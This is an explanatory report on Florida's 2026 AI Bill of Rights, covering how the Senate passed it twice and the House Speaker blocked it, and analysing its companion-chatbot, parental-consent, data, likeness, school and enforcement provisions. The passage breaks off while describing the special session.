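# Florida's AI Bill of Rights and the House's refusal to take it up in 2026

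## The dispute, the people and the institutions

The Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights is a Florida bill that the state Senate passed twice in 2026 and the state House of Representatives never voted on. On the morning of 28 April, minutes after the House opened a special session, Speaker Daniel Perez told members that they would not take the bill up, WLRN (2026) reported. The Senate met at noon and still passed the bill a second time, by 37 votes to 1, according to the Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026). The House sent the bill to a subcommittee the same day, and it died there on 29 April.

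The Senate first passed the bill as SB 482 in the regular session, the Legislature's yearly 60-day meeting, which ran from 13 January to 13 March. It passed the bill again as SB 2-D in the special session, a short extra meeting limited to subjects the governor names when calling it. Senator Jason Brodeur, who filed the second version, told colleagues it was "the same one we voted for last month" (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). The bill's best-known provision would have required a parent's consent before a child could hold an account with a companion chatbot, a program that simulates friendship or affection. The bill would have been an enforceable state statute, and it has no legal connection to the similarly named "Blueprint" on AI rights, a set of non-binding principles that the Biden White House issued in 2022.

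### The people

The main dispute is between two Republicans. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed the bill and put it on the special session's agenda, and Perez, of Miami, stopped it. Even before the dispute over AI, Perez had "long butted heads with the governor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026). DeSantis was in his last year in office, and his hold on the Legislature had weakened since he lost the 2024 Republican presidential primaries to Donald Trump. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* links the refusal to that decline and to a growing split in the state party. On the same morning, the House also turned down another DeSantis priority, a bill to loosen school vaccine requirements.

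Perez secured the speakership for the 2024–2026 term in June 2019, more than five years before he became speaker, according to Florida Politics' *Daniel Perez confirmed as House Speaker, vows to support Floridians*. In January 2026, Republicans held 84 of the 120 House seats and Democrats held 33, with three vacant, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida House of Representatives*. House Republicans could therefore have passed the bill without any Democratic votes.

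The Senate's leaders, including its president, Ben Albritton, a Republican from Wauchula, sided with the governor. Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, sponsored SB 482. Brodeur, a Republican from Lake Mary, sponsored SB 2-D and was president pro tempore, the chamber's second-ranking post. Leek was absent with leave on 28 April, when the only senator to vote against SB 2-D was Erin Grall, a Republican from Fort Pierce. She objected that the bill protected parents and consumers too weakly.

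Two other officials figure in the dispute mostly after April. Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, was Speaker-designate, the member in line to succeed Perez. He stood beside Perez when the House leaders met the press on 28 April, but he had said that the state might have to act if the federal government did not, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* that by mid-November 2026 Garrison was Speaker and was urging the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. Jim Boyd of Bradenton, who succeeded Albritton as Senate president, had voted for the bill in April.

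State Attorney General James Uthmeier, also a Republican, runs the Department of Legal Affairs, which would have enforced the bill. In September 2026, after the bill had failed, he proposed legislation that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products help people commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

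### How a Florida bill becomes law, and how a Speaker can stop one

Florida has a 40-member Senate and a 120-member House, and a bill can start in either. A legislator sponsors the bill, and the chamber's presiding officer refers it to one or more committees. Each committee can approve, amend or reject it. If it survives, the full chamber votes on it, and the other chamber then repeats the process. Both chambers must pass the same text. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. A two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. The Florida Senate's public guide, *How an Idea Becomes a Law*, notes that a bill can fail at any point in this process.

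A bill can fail without a vote. It cannot move forward if a committee declines to review it, so a committee chair can kill it by leaving it off the agenda. Andy Ballard, a political scientist at Florida State University, gave two ordinary reasons for this in WUSF's *Florida Legislature 101* (2025). Members may disagree too much to reach a compromise, or they may prefer to spend money or effort on something else.

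In the House, the chairs depend on the Speaker. The rules for the 2022–2024 term, in the Florida House of Representatives' *House Resolution 1* (2022), set out the chain of control:

- The Speaker decides which committees receive a bill and in what order, and may instead send it straight to the calendar of the full House.
- The Speaker appoints the chair, vice chair and members of every standing committee, and they serve "at the pleasure of the Speaker".
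- The chair sets the agenda for each meeting.

Under the same rules, members could appeal the Speaker's rulings on points of order to the whole House if five of them joined in, but they could not appeal the Speaker's choice of whom to recognize. The House adopted a new edition of the rules for Perez's term on 19 November 2024, in a resolution that Garrison sponsored, according to the Florida Senate's *HR 1-O* (2024).

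The events of 2026 closely fit the older text. A Speaker who dislikes a Senate bill can leave it unreferred or refer it to a committee that never hears it, and each happened to one version of this bill. The first version arrived in House "messages", the queue for items from the Senate, and stayed there until the regular session ended. The official history in the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2025) contains no House referral. The House referred the second version to the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, and the only later entry in the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026) is the bill's death the next day.

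On 28 April, Perez gave a procedural reason for not taking up the bill. He said no House member had filed one on the subject before the session began. At least under the 2022 rules, this would not have stopped him, because the Speaker could refer any bill, "whether House or Senate", or place it directly on the calendar. A matching House bill does help, because the House can then substitute the Senate's version on the floor by majority vote if both have reached the same stage. But Perez still had a choice without one, and he was open about having made it. WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) quotes him as saying the House was "fairly clear on our position".

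DeSantis had few ways to respond. The veto, a governor's strongest formal power over legislation, cannot get a bill passed. He could call a special session, and he had already called one to redraw the state's congressional districts. Under the Florida Constitution, the governor's proclamation, known as the call, names the session's purpose, and lawmakers may take up other business only if the governor adds it or two-thirds of each chamber consent. A special session can last no more than 20 consecutive days unless three-fifths of each chamber vote to extend it. On 15 April DeSantis amended the call to add AI and vaccines, but a call does not oblige either chamber to vote on anything, and the House took up only the map.

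### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is designed to keep up a personal relationship with its user over days or months, rather than to answer questions or draft text. It may play the role of a friend, confidant or romantic partner, and may retain what the user told it in earlier conversations. Replika and Character.AI are familiar examples. Caputo (2026), in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, describes them as AI systems that mimic emotional connection.

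The plain meaning is imprecise, since a general-purpose assistant can also be warm, remember a user and talk late into the night. A statute needs a more precise definition, and the bill provided one partly through exceptions, such as those for software used mainly by businesses and for teaching tools in schools.

Concern about these products extended beyond the governor's allies. In December 2025, Representative Christine Hunschofsky, a Democrat from Parkland, filed a separate House bill, HB 659, that would have required companion chatbots to tell users they were dealing with AI and to warn that the chatbots might not suit some minors. She spoke of young people forming deep bonds with AI companions that then pushed them toward self-harm, according to Jacksonville Today's *AI 'Bill of Rights' proposed in Florida Senate* (2025).

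### What preemption is, and what an executive order can do

Perez's case for leaving AI to the federal government depends on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can therefore pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject, and courts can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if the federal law does not mention the states.

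An executive order is a president's instruction to federal departments and agencies. It is weaker than a federal statute. Congress does not vote on it, and it does not by itself cancel any state's law. A president can use one to put pressure on a state by directing federal lawyers to sue or, where the law allows, directing agencies to attach conditions to funding. The state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it.

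President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 was titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Mintz, 2026). According to Jacksonville Today, it did not preempt state laws but told the Justice Department to set up a body to review those the White House considered "onerous". States out of line with federal policy risked lawsuits or the loss of money for high-speed internet. There was also no broad federal AI law for a Florida statute to conflict with. Martinez, in *Mind the Gap*, an article on SB 482 for the University of Miami's law review, noted that Congress had considered many AI bills but enacted no comprehensive one.

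When Perez said in April that AI belonged to the federal government, no federal law in force removed all of Florida's power to regulate it. He was describing the policy he favored. He said Trump had sent Congress a proposal, and he thought Congress would act soon.

### Where the bill came from

DeSantis announced the idea on 4 December 2025 in The Villages, a large retirement community in central Florida. Unless people dealt with AI properly, he warned, it could bring "an age of darkness and deceit", according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights* (2025). The plan he set out was a good deal wider than chatbots. The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) lists these proposals, among others:

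- Parents could read their child's conversations with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), set the hours of use and receive an alert if the child showed concerning behavior.
- Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, and could not sell or share personal identifying information.
- Nobody could use AI to exploit a person's name, image or likeness without consent.
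- No one could offer "licensed" therapy or mental health counseling through AI.
- Insurers could not let AI alone decide to reduce or deny a claim, and state regulators could inspect the models they used.
- State and local agencies could not use DeepSeek or other AI tools made in China.

A second package dealt with data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on. It would have stopped utilities from charging residents more to support data centers and let local governments reject proposed sites.

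DeSantis was in conflict with Washington from the start. Trump was already calling for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, and DeSantis wrote on X that he opposed "stripping Florida of our ability to legislate", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*. Trump signed his executive order a week after DeSantis announced his proposal in The Villages. Four days later, in Jupiter, DeSantis argued that his plans were consistent with even a broad reading of the order, and that Florida had the right to go ahead regardless.

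In 2021 Governor Ron DeSantis and the Legislature restricted the power of social media companies to ban political candidates. A 2024 law barred children under 14 from opening accounts on certain platforms and required a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15. The chatbot rules resemble that law. Two industry groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, were still challenging both laws in court when Leek filed SB 482 on 22 December 2025.

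Leek's bill adopted much of the December plan, including parental control, disclosure, likeness rights and limits on government contracts with AI firms tied to countries such as China. A separate bill covered data centers. The governor's proposals on insurance claims and therapy had been dropped by April at the latest. The official title of SB 2-D, which lists the bill's provisions, mentions neither.

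## What the bill would have required

Senators changed SB 482 in committee in February 2026 and again on the floor. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the first engrossed text, dated 4 March, includes all of those changes. SB 2-D appears to be the same bill under a new number. Its official title, printed in the Senate journal for 28 April, lists the same provisions in the same order, including two that senators added on the floor in March. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), the staff analysis for the special session, gives the same list of rights. Both bills would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

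### The twelve rights

The bill takes its name from a list of twelve rights. They belong to Florida residents, meaning people who have lived in the state for more than six of the past twelve months. A resident would have had the right to:

- use AI lawfully to improve their own life and other people's;
- supervise, limit and control their minor children's use of AI;
- know whether they are communicating with a person or a machine;
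- know whether AI companies are collecting their personal or biometric data, and expect those companies to protect and deidentify it;
- sue people who use AI to exploit someone's name, image or likeness commercially without consent;
- have the law's protection from crimes such as fraud, stalking and identity theft, whether or not the offender used AI;
- have the same protection from crimes that involve altering images to make them sexual;
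- know whether a political advertisement was made even partly with AI;
- sue over defamation carried out with AI;
- stop a companion chatbot from posing as a copyrighted character without the owner's written consent;
- stop one from posing as a living person without that person's written consent;
- stop generative AI from using a copyrighted character without the owner's written consent.

The list by itself would have changed very little. Residents could have exercised these rights only "in accordance with existing law", and a closing clause barred any reading of the list as "creating new or independent rights or entitlements". A listed right would therefore have had legal force only through a later section of the bill or an existing law.

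The bill's duties support some of the listed rights more fully than others. A full section sets out duties for the right to know whether one is talking to a machine. For the right to supervise a child's use of AI, the duties cover only companion chatbots and AI tools in schools. The list includes a right to know whether a company is collecting one's data, but no section requires companies to disclose this. The list also covers copyrighted characters, but no section imposes a matching duty. A studio that objected to a chatbot playing one of its characters could still have relied on federal copyright law.

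The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (February 2026) describes a 2024 state law that already covered AI in political advertising. That law requires a disclaimer only when AI-made content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened, and only if the sponsor meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The right listed in the bill is broader and covers any political advertisement made partly with AI, but the bill would not have widened the disclaimer requirement to match.

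### What counts as a companion chatbot

The binding rules on children depend on one definition. Under the engrossed text, a companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" by doing these things:

- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, in order to personalize the exchange and keep it going;
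- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue personalized to the user.

The word "and" joins the three abilities, so a system that lacks one of them falls outside the definition. Four kinds of product are also excluded even if they have all three:

- chatbots used only for customer service, a business's internal operations, or purposes such as internal research and technical assistance;
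- chatbots inside a video game or theme park that stick to the game or park and do not discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual material;
- stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship over time or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions;
- AI teaching tools that a school provides and that are not built or marketed to simulate friendship.

The theme park exclusion covers only large operators, because Florida law applies the term only to complexes of at least 25 acres with at least a million visitors a year.

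If a general-purpose assistant with memory met the bill's definition, the consent rules would reach the main chatbots as well as specialized companion apps. Such an assistant easily meets most of the test, since it converses, remembers, and can keep up a personalized dialogue for months. It is less clear whether it asks unprompted emotional questions. If a user writes that her dog has died and the assistant asks how she is coping, a company could argue that she had raised the subject, so the question was not unprompted. That argument would be much weaker if the assistant brought up her grief a week later, when she had asked for help with algebra.

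The word "capable" favors a broad reading of the companion chatbot definition, because it covers what a system can do, regardless of what its maker built or advertised it for. The same bill's definition of a school AI tool is narrower. It depends on how the product is "designed, marketed, or configured", words that the companion chatbot definition does not use.

None of the exclusions clearly covers a general assistant. The exclusion for business and research applies to a chatbot used "only" for the listed purposes, and people use general assistants for almost everything. The smart speaker exclusion applies only to stand-alone devices. The bill would therefore probably have covered a general assistant that remembers its users and asks about their feelings unprompted, but probably not one that never raises feelings unprompted. A company might have avoided the definition by switching off memory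 or emotional questions for minors, though the text is unclear on whether a system is still "capable" of something its maker has switched off for some users.

A companion chatbot platform is any platform that lets a user engage with a companion chatbot. The definition has no minimum for users or revenue.

### Duties toward minors and their parents

Platforms would have had to keep anyone under 18 from opening or holding an account without the consent of a parent or guardian. Unlike Florida's 2024 social media law, the bill would have let parents and guardians consent for a child of any age.

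The rule also covers people who never formally sign up. An "account holder" includes anyone the platform recognizes by a unique identifier during use, if the platform knows or has reason to believe that the person is a Florida resident. Under the bill, a platform that allows a minor to have an account has entered into a contract, and ordinary contract law determines the consequences.

A parent who consented would have gained considerable control. The platform would have had to let that parent:

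- receive copies of all the child's past and present conversations with the chatbot;
- limit the child's daily time on it;
- choose the days and hours when the child could use it;
- disable contact between the child and other account holders on the platform;
- receive "timely notifications" if the child expressed a wish or intent to harm themselves or others.

Parents would have had access to transcripts, with no exception for older teenagers or sensitive subjects. The alert would have gone to the parent, but the platform would have had no separate duty to direct the child to a crisis service. According to Florida Senate staff, California's recent chatbot law includes that duty and requires platforms to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide.

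The rules on closing accounts closely follow the social media law, including its deadlines. If a platform already treats an account as a minor's when it targets content or advertising, and no parent has consented, it must terminate the account. The account holder has 90 days to dispute the termination. The platform must also close an account within five business days if the minor asks, or within ten if a consenting parent asks. It must then permanently delete the personal information tied to the account, except what state or federal law requires it to keep.

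That deadline would have applied only to a "consenting" parent. A parent who never agreed to the account would have had no express right to have it closed within a set time. The bill's general ban would have prohibited the account, but the parent would have had to rely on the attorney general's office to enforce it.

Some duties would have applied to every minor's account, with or without a parent's involvement. The platform would have had to disclose that the chatbot is AI. At the start of a session and at least hourly after that, it would have had to remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. California requires these reminders every three hours. The bill would also have required the platform to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing material harmful to minors or encouraging a minor to do what such material depicts.

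The bill's term "material harmful to minors" does not cover a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm. The bill borrows the term from an existing Florida statute on pornography websites, where it means material that appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious value for minors. The video game exclusion confirms this narrow meaning because it lists self-harm and material harmful to minors as separate topics. The bill's main safeguard for a child in crisis was therefore the alert to a parent. The bill did not require platforms to prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide, although this was one of the dangers its supporters talked about most.

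### No method for checking age

The engrossed text does not expressly require age verification or specify a method for it. It also does not specify how a platform should establish that the adult giving consent is the child's parent.

This was a choice, because the Legislature had dealt with the problem two years earlier. Its 2024 statute requires websites with a substantial amount of pornography to check that visitors are 18 or older. The sites can use any commercially reasonable method, or an independent third party that must keep the visitor's identifying information anonymous and may not retain it after the check.

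Under the chatbot bill, a platform's liability would have depended on what it knew about a user's age. A platform that sorted a user into an under-18 group for advertising could not easily have denied knowing that the user was a minor. One that asked for a birth date and received a false one would have been in a much stronger position, unless it ignored other obvious signs. The Department of Legal Affairs could have adopted rules to implement the section, possibly including a verification standard. Without one, companies would have had to decide for themselves how much checking was enough to avoid a charge of recklessness.

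### Notices from every bot

The bill would also have required operators to tell users, including adults, that they were talking to a bot and not a human. Operators would have had to give this notice at the start of every conversation and at least once an hour while it continued. On a screen, it would have had to be a pop-up or another prominent notice. A voice service could have given it some other way.

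The bill defines a bot much more broadly than a companion chatbot. A bot is any automated online application for which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the work of a person. The only exemption is for bots that employees use within a business for its internal operations. A customer service chatbot on a furniture store's website would not have been subject to the rules on minors' accounts, but it would still have needed the notice. A general-purpose assistant would also have needed the notice, whether or not a court considered it a companion chatbot.

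### Personal data

AI technology companies could not have sold or disclosed users' personal information unless they had first deidentified it, so that no one could reasonably link it to a person or device. The bill makes an exception for disclosures that federal law specifically authorizes. A company holding deidentified data would also have had to:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that no one could associate the data with a user;
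- refrain from trying to reidentify it, except to test its own safeguards;
- bind anyone who received the data to the same rules by contract;
- maintain procedures to prevent accidental release.

These four duties closely resemble those in the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a 2023 privacy law, but the two measures differ in who must obey them. The 2023 law applies to businesses with more than $1 billion in global annual revenue that also meet one of several further tests, such as earning at least half of that revenue from online advertising. The AI bill defines an "artificial intelligence technology company" as any business or organization that develops AI, collects data for it, or "implements" it. Taken literally, "implements" would cover a dental practice that uses AI to schedule appointments.

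The ban is also broad. It has no exception for disclosures the user agrees to, or for passing data to a contractor that provides a routine service such as hosting. The bill does not define "personal information", so the ban's reach would have depended on the department's rules and on the courts.

### AI likenesses

Florida already required consent before anyone used a person's name, photograph or other likeness commercially. The bill would have added a separate ban on the commercial use of a likeness created with generative AI unless there was express consent, written or oral. The person could have given that consent, as could anyone they had authorized in writing to license the likeness. After the person's death, the protection would have lasted 40 years, and consent could have come from a licensee, the surviving spouse or one of the children.

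Here the injured person could sue without waiting for the attorney general. A court could order an end to the use and award damages, which could include a reasonable royalty, as well as punitive damages. If the person was a member of the armed forces, the court could add a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. News organizations could use an AI-made likeness in a genuine news report that clearly acknowledged doubts about the material's authenticity.

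### AI in schools

The school rules apply to public schools, private schools and providers of the state's voluntary prekindergarten program. Before grade 6, a school could not give students access to an AI teaching tool except in these cases:

- school staff directed and supervised the use;
- a student learning English needed it for translation or similar support;
- a student with a documented disability needed it as an accommodation.

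Schools would have had to notify the parents of minors in any grade before giving a student login details. The notice would have had to name the tool and its purpose, describe how students would use it, and explain how parents could opt out and see the child's account. If a parent opted out, a public school would have had to offer a comparable activity without penalizing the student. The bill would not have required this of private schools.

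Parents could also see what their child had done with the tool, through read-only access or within 30 days of a written request. This was much weaker than the access to companion chatbot conversations, since neither the school nor the company had to create or keep transcripts it would not otherwise have kept. The school section had no penalty of its own.

These rules would have affected tools already in Florida classrooms. In their April analysis, Florida Senate staff listed Google's Gemini, Khanmigo, Canva and Microsoft Copilot as the AI tools students used most, and noted that Miami-Dade's school district offered AI tools at no cost. A 2024 state program supports automated tutoring software for students from kindergarten through grade 5. If that software used AI, the rules would have let most students in those grades use it only under staff supervision.

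### Government contracts

Florida law already barred state and local agencies from signing contracts that would give access to people's identifying information to firms tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The bill would have barred agencies from knowingly buying AI from such firms even if the contract gave no access to that information. The ban would have covered any firm that one of those governments owned or held a controlling interest in, and any firm organized or based in one of those countries. Every bidder for an AI contract would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it was not such a firm.

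The rule was based on who the seller was and, unlike DeSantis's December plan, did not cover where the technology came from. An agency could still have bought a service from an American company that ran a Chinese model on its own computers.

From 1 July 2026, agencies could not "extend or renew a contract" with a firm in the forbidden categories. The wording is not limited to AI contracts, but the staff analyses describe it as if it were, which is probably what the drafters meant.

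### Enforcement

The Department of Legal Affairs would have enforced the rules on minors' accounts, bot notices and personal data through an existing consumer protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. That act ordinarily caps civil penalties at $10,000 for each willful violation. The bill would have allowed up to $50,000 per violation, plus attorney fees and court costs. The act's other remedies, such as court orders to stop a practice, would also have been available.

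To penalize a platform over minors' accounts, the state would have had to show that it broke the rules knowingly or recklessly. The sections on bots and personal data had no such requirement, so a company that forgot an hourly notice could have faced the same $50,000 maximum penalty as a platform that deliberately signed up children. Those two sections would also have set aside the act's usual exemptions, which shield banks and insurers in some circumstances.

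The bill would have let the department give a company a 45-day cure period to fix an alleged violation after notifying it in writing. If the company fixed the problem to the department's satisfaction and supplied proof, the department could not have sued over that violation. The department could also have warned the company in a letter that it would not get another cure period.

The bill used the word "may", so the department could refuse a company the 45 days. In deciding, it could weigh the number and frequency of violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and people's safety. Companies could offer evidence that they followed recognized standards for managing AI risk. The bill cites two of these, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework and the international standard ISO 42001, as if they were one document.

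There is one firm exception to the cure period. A platform that "willfully or knowingly disregarded" a user's age could not have it at all. This creates three levels of fault for a platform that lets in a minor without consent:

- If it made an honest mistake, the department has no penalty case.
- If it was reckless about the user's age, it has broken the law, but the department may let it fix the problem.
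- If it knowingly ignored the user's age, the department can sue without offering a cure.

Two further remedies would apply only to minors' accounts. A court could award punitive damages against a platform whose failures formed a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct. A minor could also recover up to $10,000 in damages, plus costs and attorney fees, if the case was brought within a year of when the complainant knew or should have known of the violation. The cure clause would prevent only the department from suing, so a platform that had satisfied the state could still face the minor's claim. The section also preserves any other legal remedy, so an ordinary negligence or wrongful death suit would remain possible.

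The department could investigate by issuing subpoenas and taking testimony under oath. Anyone who hid or destroyed evidence to obstruct an investigation would risk a penalty of up to $5,000 a week. The department asked for $987,062 to hire four more attorneys and two financial investigators, according to the Florida Senate's February analysis.

### Keeping investigations confidential

A companion bill, SB 7030 in the regular session and SB 4-D in the special session, would have limited public access to the department's records. Because of that limit, it needed approval from two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, according to the Florida Senate's staff summary.

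Under the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 7030* (2026), everything the department received through a notice of violation or an investigation would have stayed confidential while the investigation was active. The department could still share it with other government bodies, use it in its own work, or release some of it to alert the public or find victims. Once a case closed, the file would have become public, apart from:

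- information that another exemption already protected;
- details that identified people;
- computer forensic reports;
- anything that revealed weaknesses in a company's data security;
- a company's proprietary information.

The definition of "proprietary information" is narrow, so a company could not have kept an embarrassing safety record secret merely by calling it confidential. The company must own or control the information, treat it as private, and not have released it except under a legal duty or a confidentiality agreement. The information must also not be readily available elsewhere, and its disclosure must threaten the company's competitive position.

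The list does not include the content of children's conversations. Unless another exemption applied, chat logs in a closed file could have become public after the department removed the identifying details. The confidentiality rules would have expired on 2 October 2031 unless the Legislature renewed them.

### One account, from discovery to penalty

Suppose the bill had taken effect, and a 15-year-old who has always lived in Tampa opened an account with a companion chatbot in September 2026, entering her real birth date. If the platform never contacted her parents, it would be in breach from the first day for allowing a minor to hold an account without their consent. If it also placed her in a teenage group for advertising, it would have to terminate the account because it had treated her as a minor.

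In November her mother finds the app and complains to the Department of Legal Affairs. The department opens an investigation and subpoenas the platform's records, which contain the birth date and the advertising group. Together they are strong evidence that the platform knew her age, and the department sends the platform written notice of the alleged violation.

The company will want 45 days to correct the violation, but it cannot have them if it knowingly disregarded the girl's age. The department may allow the cure period if it concludes that the company was only reckless, perhaps because no one checked the database that held her birth date. The company could then ask her mother for consent. If the mother refuses, the company must close the account, but the girl has 90 days to dispute the termination, twice as long as the cure period. The company could meet the 45-day deadline if the girl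 asked to leave, since it would then have to close the account within five business days. Otherwise, the department would have to decide whether a termination still in progress counted as a cure.

If the company does not cure the violation, the department can sue for up to $50,000, plus fees and costs. The mother can bring a separate case on her daughter's behalf for up to $10,000. If a court treats the account as one violation, these two sums total at most $60,000. The company could also face punitive damages if the girl's account was part of a pattern.

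If the girl instead claims to be 19, the platform has not classed her as a minor, and it has no express duty to check her age. There would probably be no penalty unless the department had other evidence of recklessness, such as months of conversations about ninth grade that the platform had analyzed and ignored.

Now suppose that a platform has 1,000 accounts like the first one. The bill does not define a single violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts. The figures below are an illustration only:

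| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The platform's practice as a whole | 1 | $50,000 |
| Each account without consent | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Each missed duty, with three missed per account | 3,000 | $150 million |

If all 1,000 minors also sued and won the full amount, their claims would add $10 million. Counting violations by account seems most natural, because the central duty concerns each minor who holds an account, but the bill gives courts little guidance. The drafters could have avoided this problem by defining a separate violation, as the law on likenesses, which the same bill amends, does for members of the armed forces by counting each commercial transaction separately.

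### How the text changed

The bill became longer and, for most companies, less burdensome between December and March. Leek's original, the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), had 23 pages. The Appropriations Committee replaced it on 18 February with a 32-page substitute, *CS for SB 482* (2026), and senators then made two notable additions on the floor.

| Provision | Filed, December 2025 | Committee, February 2026 | Engrossed, March 2026 |
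|---|---|---|---|
| Rights on the list | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Companion chatbot | Can meet social needs, "including" through human-like features and a lasting relationship | Must have three specific abilities | No change |
| Exclusions | 3 | 4, with school tools added and theme parks joined to video games | No change |
| Cure period | None | 45 days, if the department agrees | No change |
| Bot notice | Pop-up for every bot | Pop-up or other notice, with internal business bots exempt | No change |
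| Personal data | No sale or disclosure unless deidentified | No change | Exception for disclosures that federal law authorizes |
| AI tools in schools | No rules | Parental notice, opt-out and account access | Limit on use before grade 6 |

The new chatbot definition changed the bill's reach the most. The filed version listed human-like features and a lasting relationship only as examples of how a system might meet social needs, so a court could have found others. The committee replaced those examples with conditions that a system had to meet. The filed version could easily have covered a general assistant that never asked an emotional question, but there was a good argument that the later versions did not.

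The committee also created the exception for AI-made likenesses in news reports, and it narrowed the likeness rules by removing government bodies from the definition of a "person" who could break them. Of the rights listed in the bill, the three the committee added, on copyrighted characters and living people, have the least support in its other provisions. The core rules for minors' accounts and the $50,000 and $10,000 maximums stayed almost the same from the first version to the last.

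## How the Senate passed the bill twice and the House never voted

The Senate voted on the bill four times in 2026, in two committees and twice on the floor, and senators cast only three votes against it in all. House members never voted on it, even in committee, or on either of the two House bills on the same subject.

### The regular session

Senate leaders sent SB 482 to two committees on 7 January, six days before the session opened. The Commerce and Tourism Committee, which Leek chaired, approved it 10–0 on 21 January. Leek filed a complete rewrite on 16 February and replaced it with another at 1:06 p.m. on the 17th, according to the Florida Senate's tracking page. The Appropriations Committee met at 1:30 p.m. on the 18th, so its members had had the second rewrite for about 24 hours when they approved it 18–0. The same day, the committee voted 17–0 for SB 7030, the companion bill on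 confidential investigations.

The bill then waited two weeks. Senators put it on the floor agenda for 25 February but carried it over that day and the next. On 4 March they took it up, adopted two amendments and passed it 35–2. The Senate's official bill history gives the vote totals but not the names of the two opponents.

Few people in Tallahassee expected the bill to get further. On the day of the Senate vote, Russon's *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* (2026) reported that the bill was likely to die in the House because Perez wanted the federal government to lead on AI. Two days later, WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026) described it as already stuck there.

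The House received SB 482 on 5 March. The last entry in the bill's history, dated 13 March, is "Died in Messages", which means that the House never started work on it. A Senate bill stays in messages until the House takes it up, and the Speaker decides when that happens. Under the rules for 2022–2024, in the Florida House of Representatives' *HR 1O* (2022), the chamber considers Senate messages "at the time and in the order determined by the Speaker". A bill in messages has not had its first reading in the House and is not before any House committee, so members ordinarily have no occasion to debate it, amend it or vote on it. SB 482 spent eight days in messages before the session ended.

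The late arrival probably made the bill easier to ignore, but the House could still have passed it. Under the same rules, after the 45th day of a regular session (26 February in 2026), a House committee only has to give notice of a meeting by 4:30 p.m. on the previous day. The Speaker could also have skipped the committees.

### The two House bills

House members had their own versions of the bill well before March. Representative Alex Rizo, a Republican, filed HB 1395 on 9 January, and the Senate's tracking page listed it as "identical" to SB 482 as Leek had first filed it. On 15 January the House referred it to four panels, twice as many as SB 482 faced in the Senate:

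- the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee;
- the Civil Justice & Claims Subcommittee;
- the State Affairs Committee;
- the Commerce Committee.

HB 1395 never got past the first of these, the Information Technology subcommittee. The Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026) lists the bill as having died there on 13 March, with no committee vote or agenda placement. The House sent SB 2-D to the same subcommittee in April.

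The other House bill was HB 659, which Hunschofsky had filed in December. It dealt only with companion chatbots, but in some ways it was stricter than the Senate's bill. According to the Florida Senate's *HB 659* (2026), platforms would have had to verify users' ages, which SB 482 did not expressly require. They would also have had to have certain protocols in place before a chatbot could engage with anyone, and file reports with the attorney general's office. HB 659 also died on 13 March, in the Industries & Professional Activities Subcommittee.

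The House had a Republican bill that copied the governor's preferred text and a narrower Democratic one, and it advanced neither. Both met the House filing deadline, which under the 2022–2024 rules is noon on the first day of the regular session, 13 January in 2026.

By March, HB 1395 was also out of date. It still matched Leek's original bill, but the Senate had since rewritten the chatbot definition, added a cure period and written new rules for schools. The House can substitute a Senate bill for its own on the floor only if the two are "substantially similar in wording" and have the same specific purpose. Someone could have argued that the two bills no longer met that test, but the question never came up because HB 1395 never reached the floor.

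### The governor adds AI to the special session

A Florida bill does not carry over from one session to the next, so the Senate needed a new bill after 13 March. The governor had already called a special session for 20–24 April, but his proclamation of 7 January limited it to the "sole and exclusive purpose" of redrawing the state's congressional districts and dealing with any lawsuits over them. He chose late April partly to wait for a US Supreme Court decision, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, on the use of race in drawing districts.

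Because that call did not mention AI, lawmakers could have introduced the bill under the Florida Constitution only with the consent of two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate could easily have reached two-thirds, but the House Speaker opposed the bill.

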